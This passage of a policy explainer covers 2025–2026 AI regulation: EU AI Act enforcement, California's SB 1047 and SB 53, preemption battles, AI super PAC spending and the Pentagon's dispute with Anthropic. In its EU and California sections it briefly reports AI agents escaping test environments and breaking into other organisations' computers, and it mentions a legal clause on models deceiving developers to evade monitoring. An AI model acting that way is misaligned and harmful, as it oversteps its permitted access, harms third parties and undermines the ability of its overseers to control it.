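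The Commission can demand information, examine a model, require a provider to reduce risks, and restrict, withdraw or recall the model. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum once turnover passes €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million.

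Under these rules, a company does not need the Commission's permission to release a model, although Cruz and Schatz both spoke of European preapproval at the 2025 hearing. But the Commission can remove a model from the market after its release, which the Commerce Department could not do under Biden's order.

### The Code of Practice

The Act gives little detail on how to test for loss of control or how secure a model's weights should be. The Commission asked independent experts to write a voluntary code on these points, with input from about a thousand companies, researchers and civil-society groups. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who warns of catastrophic risks, chaired one of the drafting groups. The Commission published the code on 10 July 2025 in three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

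Only providers of systemic-risk models need the safety chapter. A company that signs it must:

- write a framework that sets risk levels for its models, and estimate when it expects to reach the next level;
- examine each model for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, and consider other risks too;
- decide before release whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and hold back or change the model if it is not;
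- bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is comparable to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator is available;
- protect unreleased weights from thieves and insiders;
- send the AI Office a report on each model, and report serious incidents within deadlines that range from two to fifteen days.

Under the code, a company sets its own limit for acceptable risk and has to justify it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already had frameworks of this kind, so signing required less new work from them than from a company without one. The code also gives regulators a company's own forecast of when its models will become more dangerous, which regulators usually lack.

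OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Mistral signed all the chapters of the code that applied to them. OpenAI said its signature showed a commitment to providing secure AI to Europeans, and that Europe should now focus on building. Anthropic said the code matched its own principles of transparency and safety. Google signed but complained that parts of the code departed from EU copyright law, could slow approvals and might expose trade secrets. Mistral signed a week after its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, had joined other European business leaders in asking for a two-year pause in the Act.

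Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. It called the copyright chapter an overreach and said other parts of the code would harm innovation. Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. Meta also gave away the weights of its Llama models and could not recall copies that other people had downloaded, a practical difficulty that Kaplan did not stress. Both companies still had to obey the Act and show by other means that they did.

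Catastrophic risk shaped the safety chapter more than it shaped any other part of the European rules. Most of the companies' public objections were about copyright and legal uncertainty, and xAI accepted the safety chapter.

### What the digital omnibus changed

In July 2025, business leaders asked the European Commission for a pause in implementing the AI Act, and it refused. In November 2025, it proposed delaying a large part of the Act in a package called the digital omnibus. By then the Trump administration had attacked European technology rules, and a report by Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, had persuaded many governments that regulation was holding Europe back. In its proposal, the Commission promised a "clear, simple, and innovation-friendly implementation" of the Act.

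The EU published the final text, Regulation 2026/1744, on 24 July 2026 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). It postponed the rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk AI inside regulated products to 2 August 2028 (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The regulation also bans AI that produces child sexual abuse material or fake nude images of real people, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a summary from the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS. Providers have until 2 December 2026 to add certain markings to AI-generated content.

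Frontier developers got no such delay. Constantin notes that the omnibus left the duties for systemic-risk models unchanged, and Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* found that it did not directly affect the Commission's powers over model providers. The omnibus also expanded the AI Office's enforcement role, which now includes supervising systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). The office would therefore generally supervise a chatbot that OpenAI builds on its own model, though exceptions leave some systems to national authorities.

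The Commission proposed the omnibus to improve competitiveness, so it had to choose which rules to ease. The high-risk rules burden thousands of European businesses, and the technical standards they depended on were late. The model rules mostly burden a few American companies, most of which had already signed the code. This difference probably protected the model rules as much as any fear of superintelligence did. In May 2025, von der Leyen had said that officials once expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050 but now expected it in 2026, a claim that dozens of scientists asked her to withdraw. Her Commission still proposed the delays six months later.

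### Enforcement from August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them for another year. In the meantime, the AI Office met with companies to discuss how to assess and reduce risks, in what it calls technical compliance dialogues. The Commission says on its AI Act help pages that these dialogues remain its "first tool of choice", and that it may use its formal powers when the dialogues are not enough.

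Those powers took effect on 2 August 2026. In *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the European Commission also announced a confidential channel for whistleblowers at AI companies and a scientific panel of sixty independent experts. Lawfare cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

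The Commission sent its first information requests within weeks. Henna Virkkunen, its vice-president for technology, confirmed them on 29 August, according to the Chinese legal commentary *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (Huxiu, 2026). The more than thirty recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The requests came after AI agents had broken out of safety tests and into other organisations' computers that summer.

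The incidents also changed the Commission's tone. On 11 September its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said it was high time for the providers to "get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases. The Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly in connection with particular incidents (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

### The Commission's answer on pacing

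The next day Amodei published an essay asking the industry to slow down. He promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic and asked Washington for an antitrust waiver so that competitors could coordinate on safety. Constantin observes that the essay never mentions Europe, although much of what Amodei described was already law there. This is a fair point about testing and incident reports, but the Act does not limit how fast a company improves its models or require it to let outside evaluators work on its premises.

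The Act does not settle the antitrust problem either. Since 2004, companies have had to judge for themselves whether an agreement breaks EU competition law. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, writes that Europe "has nobody to ask" for a waiver. That is true of the kind of waiver Amodei wanted from Washington, but the Commission can give informal guidance on new questions. An American waiver would not protect the companies from EU law if their agreement restricted competition in Europe.

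The Commission's first answer came on 14 September, when Regnier said that companies must prove their services are safe for citizens if they want to operate in the EU (Reuters, *EU demands proof of safety from AI firms*, The Jerusalem Post). Two days later von der Leyen told Parliament she would invite the main labs to discuss how to "support ongoing industry efforts to pace the frontier" (The News International, *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks*, 2026). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown* that she gave no date and named no companies. Von der Leyen argued that if the people building the technology think it is time to slow down, Europe should think so too.

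She offered a conversation, but no waiver or new limit on development. Members of Parliament gave her a mixed response. According to Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026), the sceptics noted that most leading developers are outside Europe.

On 22 September the Commission joined leaders and ministers from 21 countries in calling for mandatory testing before release and a possible international oversight body. German Chancellor Friedrich Merz signed, although Germany had opposed binding rules for models in 2023. France, the United States, China and Britain did not sign, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*.

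By then Europeans had a new reason to worry about depending on American models. In June a US order had led Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models from customers everywhere. Zach Meyers of CERRE, a Brussels think tank, said that a country cut off from advanced models could be left extremely vulnerable (Chan, 2026, *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*). This dependence also makes it awkward for the Commission to use its recall power, because a recall would cut European businesses off from tools they rely on.

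EU leaders held their first AI summit in Dublin on 13 November, with competitiveness first on the agenda. *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc’s first AI summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Mensch and Hinton were to brief the leaders, and that the EU's plan for seven giant AI data centres had stalled over money. Five days later, officials from the member states met as the AI Board. The European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026) lists AI incidents and the automation of AI research among the subjects discussed, but not pacing.

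### The inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission pressed harder on the summer's incidents. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three other organisations. Both companies volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Virkkunen said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

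Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these cases (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market. According to Huxiu's commentary, a model that escapes during internal testing may therefore fall outside the duties altogether, however dangerous it is.

There is a good argument that the Act also reaches models before release. According to the Commission's help pages, a provider has to tell the Commission once it knows that a model in development will be among the most advanced, which can happen well before release. The Act's recitals also refer to managing systemic risks throughout a model's life. And a company that already sells other models in Europe has to secure those, whatever happens to the one still in development. Still, the drafters in 2023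 were thinking mainly of commercial products, and the people most worried about an intelligence explosion fear what a model might do before it goes on sale.

On 6 December 2026 the Commission was still assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. It had not opened a formal investigation but could do so before the end of the month, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

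## California's safety bills and the fight over federal preemption

California's legislature first tried to regulate AI companies through the courts, whereas the European Union gave a regulator the power to fine them and recall their models. SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco, would have made developers liable in court for taking too little care to prevent a catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, also by Wiener, which mainly requires companies to disclose how they manage the risk of such catastrophes.

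### What the two bills required

Both bills used the threshold from Biden's order, 10^26 operations. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model only if its training also cost more than $100 million. SB 53 has no cost test, but most of its duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), SB 53 also counts computation used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the threshold. This partly addresses criticism of Biden's threshold, though the computation a model uses to reason still does not count.

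| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Harm in view | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure or from a model's own crimes | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident |
| Duty before release | No release if the risk of such harm is unreasonable | A public report on the model, with risk assessments from large developers |
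| Shutdown | Ability to halt training and every copy the developer controls | None |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the training computation, then 30% for repeat violations, plus damages | $1 million per violation |

The central duty in SB 1047 was to take "reasonable care", the ordinary standard of American negligence law, under which a court asks what a sensible company would have done in the same position. Courts were to consider, among other things, how a developer's safety protocol compared with those of companies making similarly powerful models. The attorney general could ask for a court order against any violation but, except in whistleblower cases, could seek a fine only if the violation caused harm or theft, or posed an imminent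 threat to public safety. For a model whose computation cost $100 million, the first fine could reach $10 million and later ones $30 million.

SB 53 requires much less. A large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it decides whether a model is dangerous, what it does in response and how it protects the model's weights. The state can fine a company for breaking its own framework, but has little power over a framework that covers every listed topic weakly. A company can therefore lower its risk of a fine by promising less, although rivals and journalists can read what it promised. Only the attorney general can sue for these fines, according to the full text of the law in GovBuddy's *SB 53*. The law also protects employees who work on safety if they warn the authorities about a catastrophic danger.

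Although its penalties are modest, SB 53 requires large developers to regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. This requirement covers the period before release, when it is disputed how far the EU's AI Act applies. The summaries are confidential, so the public cannot judge them.

The definition of an incident matters as much as the deadline. SB 1047 would have counted a model acting without a user's request as an incident if this demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. SB 53 counts a loss of control only if it injures or kills someone. A separate clause in SB 53 covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour and only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. An AI agent that escapes a test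 and breaks into another company's computers, as happened in the summer of 2026, could fall outside both clauses.

### Where the companies stood

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047 because they feared it might hamper innovation, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Wiener that the federal government should set rules about national security and that the bill could drive engineers out of the state. Meta objected to the bill's effect on open-weight models, because a developer that gives its weights away cannot control what other people do with them but might have been held responsible for the results. The final text partly addressed this objection by limiting the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control.

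Anthropic at first withheld its support. It asked Wiener to drop both the penalties for companies that had not yet caused harm and a proposed new regulator. Wiener accepted several of its changes. In August 2024 Amodei wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that he was not certain. Musk said the decision was tough but that California should probably pass the bill.

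The companies fought SB 53 less. Anthropic endorsed it in September 2025 but said it would prefer a federal standard. OpenAI did not formally oppose the bill, but in August it had urged Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they followed Europe's code of practice or had a testing agreement with the federal government. The law grants a small part of this request by letting the Office of Emergency Services accept federal incident-reporting rules in place of California's. After Newsom signed the bill, OpenAI welcomed the prospect of alignment with federal rules, and Meta called the law a positive step. TechNet, a trade group whose members include Google, had opposed the bill.

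### Newsom's reasons

Newsom (2024) made two main objections in his veto message. He argued that SB 1047 could give the public a "false sense of security" by covering only the largest and most expensive models, because smaller ones might prove equally dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored how people used a model, so it would apply the same strict standards even to a large system performing the most basic functions. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe, and said that a California-only approach might be justified if Congress failed to act. But he wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do.

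Four months later, DeepSeek's cheaply trained R1 gave some support to Newsom's first objection. Yet he then signed a law with the same threshold, which also doesn't distinguish high-risk uses, such as in a hospital, from trivial ones. Zvi Mowshowitz, who publishes a newsletter as thezvi, never believed that Newsom thought SB 1047 wasn't comprehensive enough, and pointed instead to heavy lobbying and political calculation. He may be right, but the veto and the signing are easier to reconcile than he allows, because a crude threshold does more damage in a law that can stop a release than in one that requires a report.

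Governor Newsom also faced pressure from people who had no frontier model to protect. Fortune (2024) reported that Fei-Fei Li, a prominent computer scientist whose start-up had raised $230 million, had argued that SB 1047 would harm American innovation. Newsom chose her to help lead the group that would advise him on new rules. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* reported that prominent California Democrats such as Nancy Pelosi had also been nervous about the bill.

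In June 2025, Newsom's working group called for transparency requirements and whistleblower protections, which Wiener wrote into SB 53. The group's report gave Newsom grounds to sign the bill. The California Governor's Office (2025) also justified the law by the federal government's failure to enact "comprehensive, sensible AI policy". In his signing message, quoted in Axios' *Newsom signs major California AI bill* (2025), Newsom said that if Congress adopted standards at least as protective, California would need to align its law with them to spare businesses duplicate rules.

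### Why disclosure passed and liability failed

SB 53 imposed little new burden on the companies it covered. The legislature found that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, though not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. The law mostly made this practice mandatory. SB 1047, by contrast, would have exposed these companies to damages that nobody could estimate in advance.

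Disclosure was also easier to agree on than a duty of reasonable care. To apply that duty, a court would have had to decide how much precaution is enough against a disaster that has never happened, when experts disagree about whether it is likely. A legislator who expects superintelligence in three years would answer very differently from one who thinks it is science fiction. Both can vote for disclosure, because it gives the state some warning if the danger is real and creates only a little unnecessary paperwork for companies if it isn't.

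Even so, Wiener had to weaken the bill to get it passed. A California State Assembly analysis lists the concessions, including a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and a narrower definition of some incidents, which now had to result in actual harm. Lawmakers also let companies with revenue below $500 million file a simpler report. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, while the European Commission can fine companies up to 3%.

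Politics had also shifted. By September 2025 Newsom was one of Trump's most prominent opponents, and the administration had just failed to stop states from regulating AI. Signing an AI law now benefited him politically in a way it would not have in 2024. But the difference between the two bills' requirements for companies better explains why he signed the second, because New York took a similar path under another governor.

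New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which Assemblymember Alex Bores co-wrote, in June 2025. That version prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, as SB 1047 would have done, and allowed fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after lawmakers agreed to bring it close to SB 53. The signed law requires companies to publish their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois later passed its own transparency law, SB 315.

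### The moratorium and the executive order

Republicans in Congress had tried to end this kind of lawmaking before any of the three states finished. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed Trump's budget bill with a clause that barred states from enforcing most laws regulating AI for ten years. Supporters argued that hundreds of state bills would stifle a young industry and help China, but they proposed no federal rules to replace the state laws. According to the Financial Times, lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft urged the Senate to keep the ban. Amodei opposed it in the *New York Times*, calling ten years far too long for a technology changing so quickly.

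Senate budget rules forced Ted Cruz to recast the ban as a condition on federal broadband money. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican whose state had passed a law protecting musicians from AI imitations of their voices, negotiated a shorter version with him and then abandoned it. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 for her amendment to remove the ban, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina opposed. The margin exaggerates the opposition to the ban, since Cruz and other supporters joined the majority once they knew they had lost. Still, Republican governors and attorneys general had lobbied hard against it, mostly to protect laws about children, fraud and artists, and few of them were thinking about AI escaping human control.

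In an executive order signed on 11 December 2025, Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones. States with laws on that list could lose some broadband money. Trump also asked White House officials to draft a bill for Congress that would override state rules, with exceptions for subjects such as child safety.

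A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order has worked slowly. The Justice Department formed its task force in January 2026. In April it joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, which the order had criticised by name. That law does not address frontier AI safety, the subject of SB 53. The order did not deter states from making frontier rules either. Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week after Trump signed the order. In November 2026 the industry's largest political group was still campaigning for Congress to preempt state AI laws, which the order could not do.

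### The money on both sides

Leading the Future is a network of super PACs, which are committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. It wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that it started in August 2025 with about $100 million. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, according to filings, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among the largest donors.

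A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) found that Amodei personally gave it $1 million. Anthropic gave millions more to an associated nonprofit, on condition that none of it went to elections. The condition limits how Anthropic's own money can be used, but a gift for other work can free a group's remaining funds for campaigning. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million from AI developers and leading individuals before the midterms, across both camps. The centre, which wants stricter campaign finance law, sees the two camps as parts of one effort by a very small group of people to decide how government treats their industry.

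Each network runs one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans, and the ads rarely focus on AI policy. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, describes one ad that praised a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA" and another that called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Disclosure is also in dispute. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) cites The Intercept's finding that Leading the Future moved more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, a practice that a watchdog says broke federal rules. Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept.

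The two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, by Sledge's count from Federal Election Commission records. Of that, $21.3 million went into the Democratic primary for New York's 12th District, where Bores was running for Congress. Stan gives slightly higher figures for that race, with more than $8.1 million from Leading the Future against Bores and about $15 million from Public First for him. Bores lost in June despite the larger spending on his side, but Leading the Future did not gain an ally, because the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Bores said afterwards that the spending had helped to raise the issue.

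The AI groups then moved their money to safer races. Late in October, Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on seats its candidates were already likely to win. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) explains that the cryptocurrency industry had used this method before, because giving small sums to likely winners rewards friends and produces an impressive success rate. Super PACs on both sides also spent money on state elections, as Chenoweth (2026) reported from Arizona in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*.

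### What the November elections showed

Democrats won control of Congress on 3 November. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, attributes part of their success to anger about data centres. Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. The AI groups had spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. Leading the Future spent more on Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina, than on any other candidate in a competitive race. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". Andrews won, despite industry spending that White puts at nearly $4.1 million and Stan at $4.8 million.

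Public First described the results as a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation, though its own record in individual races was mixed. It spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans, the Republican incumbent in Colorado's 8th District, who lost. But it also spent $960,000 to help Rhett Marques win the Republican primary in Alabama's 2nd District, and he lost in November to the Democrat Shomari Figures. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) also lists four Republican Senate candidates who lost despite support from Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group. The group's advertisement in Kansas promoted AI and warned that left-wing politicians would regulate it for their own benefit.

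Most Republicans backed by either AI network lost, as would be expected in a good year for Democrats, whatever voters thought about AI. In White's tally, the side backed by technology money lost nine of the twelve competitive races decided by the next morning, but she combines AI with cryptocurrency, and the largest loss by far, $64 million in Ohio, was cryptocurrency money. The elections are still good evidence that AI money could not rescue weak candidates or make data centres popular. Altman had concluded in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Hardly anybody asked voters whether they wanted SB 53, a stricter law or a federal one, so the results are poor evidence on that question.

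### One national rule or several state ones

The best argument for a single national rule is that a developer trains one model and offers it in every state, so the strictest large state can end up setting policy for people who never voted for its legislators. Conflicting definitions and deadlines also burden a start-up more than they do Google. The federal government has classified knowledge of weapons and foreign hackers that no state agency can match. California's legislature accepted a version of the argument for a single rule within the state when it passed SB 53, which overrides any new city or county rules on catastrophic risk from frontier developers.

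Supporters of state action reply that there is no national rule to conflict with. Congress has not passed one since Altman asked for licences in 2023, and anyone who expects superintelligence within a few years cannot assume that waiting a few more is harmless. States can also try ideas on a small scale and copy the ones that work. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that Newsom presented his law as a blueprint for other states, and New York largely followed it.

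The complaint that state laws form a patchwork is weak so far for frontier safety. A company that can report an incident to New York within 72 hours can also meet California's usual fifteen-day limit, and the same published framework will cover much of what both states require. The complaint is stronger for the many state bills on hiring, insurance, chatbots and deepfakes, which differ far more and affect far more businesses. A national standard also doesn't require a moratorium on state laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, so Congress could leave the state laws in force until it enacts a replacement.

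## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Congress has passed no law on fully autonomous weapons, so in early 2026 the limits on the US military's use of AI depended partly on the wording of contracts. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Anthropic's models for anything the law allows. Anthropic would not permit two uses, and the department responded by declaring the company a risk to national security. Two federal courts have reached opposite results on whether it could.

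### The contract and its two exclusions

Anthropic had been the AI company most enthusiastic about national security work, according to an interview in The New York Times' *Why the Pentagon Wants to Destroy Anthropic*. In the summer of 2024, it reached an agreement with the Biden administration to let the military use its Claude models in classified settings.

The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after vetting it for 18 months, and in July 2025 awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. This account comes from Judge Rita Lin, who later heard one of the two lawsuits, and is based mostly on facts that neither side disputed (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026).

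The military used versions of Claude called Claude Gov, on looser terms than ordinary customers get. The terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon picks and attacks its targets without a human decision. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing these prohibitions.

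In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. Officials told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* gives the wording as "all lawful purposes". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services include such a clause, so the demand did not single out Anthropic.

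Dario Amodei negotiated by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, from December to March. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, the government can lawfully buy records of people's movements and web browsing, so a promise to obey the law would not prevent it from using a model to combine them into a profile of any citizen.

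The Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If that is true, the dispute was mainly about whether a supplier could write the limit into the contract, since the two sides differed little on what the military would do with Claude in the near future.

### The ultimatum

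Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. But he said his other vendors had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. that Friday to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act, the law behind Biden's reporting rule, to make it supply Claude without restrictions.

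Amodei answered publicly on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. He had also offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

On the afternoon of 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" on social media and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic. Read literally, this ban would have covered Amazon and Google, which sell services to the Pentagon and also provide Anthropic with computing power.

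The formal letter, dated 3 March, only excluded Anthropic from supplying the department's national security systems, directly or through contractors. thezvi argued in *Anthropic Officially, Arbitrarily and Capriciously Designated a Supply Chain Risk* that Hegseth was using his full legal power, and that the letter looked like a retreat only because he had threatened more than that power allowed. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the letter, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft and wrote that "we are very close here", but they never signed it.

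### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon hours after the government punished Anthropic, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. Altman said he shared Anthropic's two red lines, and OpenAI published part of the contract to show how it protected them.

The published text of OpenAI's contract allows the Pentagon to use the company's models for all lawful purposes. It bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control, and requires any handling of private information to comply with the Fourth Amendment and the main surveillance laws. Critics pointed out that these limits mostly repeat existing rules, and that the Pentagon writes its own policy on autonomous weapons. OpenAI replied that the contract refers to the rules as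 they stood at signing, so later changes to them would not loosen its limits.

After several days of criticism, OpenAI and the department added a sentence to their deal barring intentional use of the models for domestic surveillance of Americans. OpenAI also said that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement. Altman admitted that the original deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy".

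In a leaked message to staff, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". He later apologised for the tone. His criticism was fair for the first version of OpenAI's contract, which prohibited little that the law allowed. But OpenAI also kept some practical control, saying it would run the models only in the cloud, keep its own safety systems in place and involve staff with security clearances. Anthropic's terms were stricter, but the company could not tell whether the military kept to them.

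If OpenAI's description is right, the Pentagon accepted a supplier with more technical power to interrupt its work than Anthropic had. That would suggest the Pentagon was less concerned about a model failing in combat than about the principle that the government decides which lawful uses to make of a product. OpenAI had conceded that principle, but it still said that Anthropic should not be designated a supply-chain risk, and some of its employees joined Google employees in filing briefs supporting Anthropic.

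### Two laws and two courts

A supply-chain risk designation lets the government exclude a supplier from sensitive purchases and stop contractors from using its products in that work. Congress mainly had foreign sabotage in mind, such as a hostile state hiding a flaw in a network switch. Anthropic is the first American company to receive this designation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

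Hegseth used two laws. Section 3252 of Title 10, which dates from 2010, applies to national security systems such as command networks and weapons. It defines supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. Before acting, the secretary must consult his officials, find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and notify Congress. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* noted that the government had never publicly used the law against any company.

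Section 4713 of Title 41 comes from a 2018 law on federal purchasing. Its definition is broader because it covers manipulation of a product by any person. The section also lets an agency exclude a supplier before hearing its objections in urgent cases.

Challenges under the 2018 law go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic had to bring its other complaints, including those about Trump's and Hegseth's posts, in a trial court. It filed both cases on 9 March, and the trial court case went to Judge Lin in San Francisco.

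### The case for the Pentagon

Voters choose the president, the Senate confirms the defence secretary, and Congress and the courts can restrain both. Nobody elected Amodei, and if a supplier can forbid something that the law permits, a private company sets part of the country's military policy and citizens cannot vote that company out. Leaving these decisions to elected government protects people on every side of politics, because another supplier might refuse to let its software support an ally, or enforce a law, that Anthropic's admirers care about.

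The terms also had to work in wartime. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had told the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception to a red line. A commander under missile attack cannot wait for a company to approve an exception. Michael also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei assured the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use, but officials could reasonably wonder whether it would object the next time.

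An aircraft manufacturer does not approve each mission, and an air force can take apart an aircraft it owns to inspect it. A language model is harder to inspect. Its maker trains it to refuse certain requests, and nobody can tell which ones by examining the billions of numbers inside it. Government lawyers told Lin that models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the department cannot evaluate them as it would hardware. It therefore has to trust the supplier with every new model. Contractors also build Claude into products they sell to the military, so ending Anthropic's own contract would not have removed the department's dependence on the company.

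Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, accepts that a company may criticise the government and refuse to work for it. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), he objects to a vendor taking on essential work while keeping control over lawful uses of its product, because commanders then cannot be certain what the product will do.

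### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic told the court that it cannot access, change or shut down a model once the military has it. The model stays the same until the department replaces it with a new one, which the department and its cloud providers test first. The government offered no evidence to the contrary. In a memo dated 2 March, Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation, but by the summer the government's lawyers had stopped defending that claim. They argued only that a future model might contain hidden flaws, and conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier in itself than any other opaque model.

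The remaining question was whether the department could trust Anthropic in particular. Michael's memo gave several reasons for doubt, including the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Anthropic argued that this was punishment for its opinions, which the First Amendment forbids. It estimated that the measures could cost it several billion dollars in revenue in 2026. More than a hundred business customers wrote to the company with worried questions.

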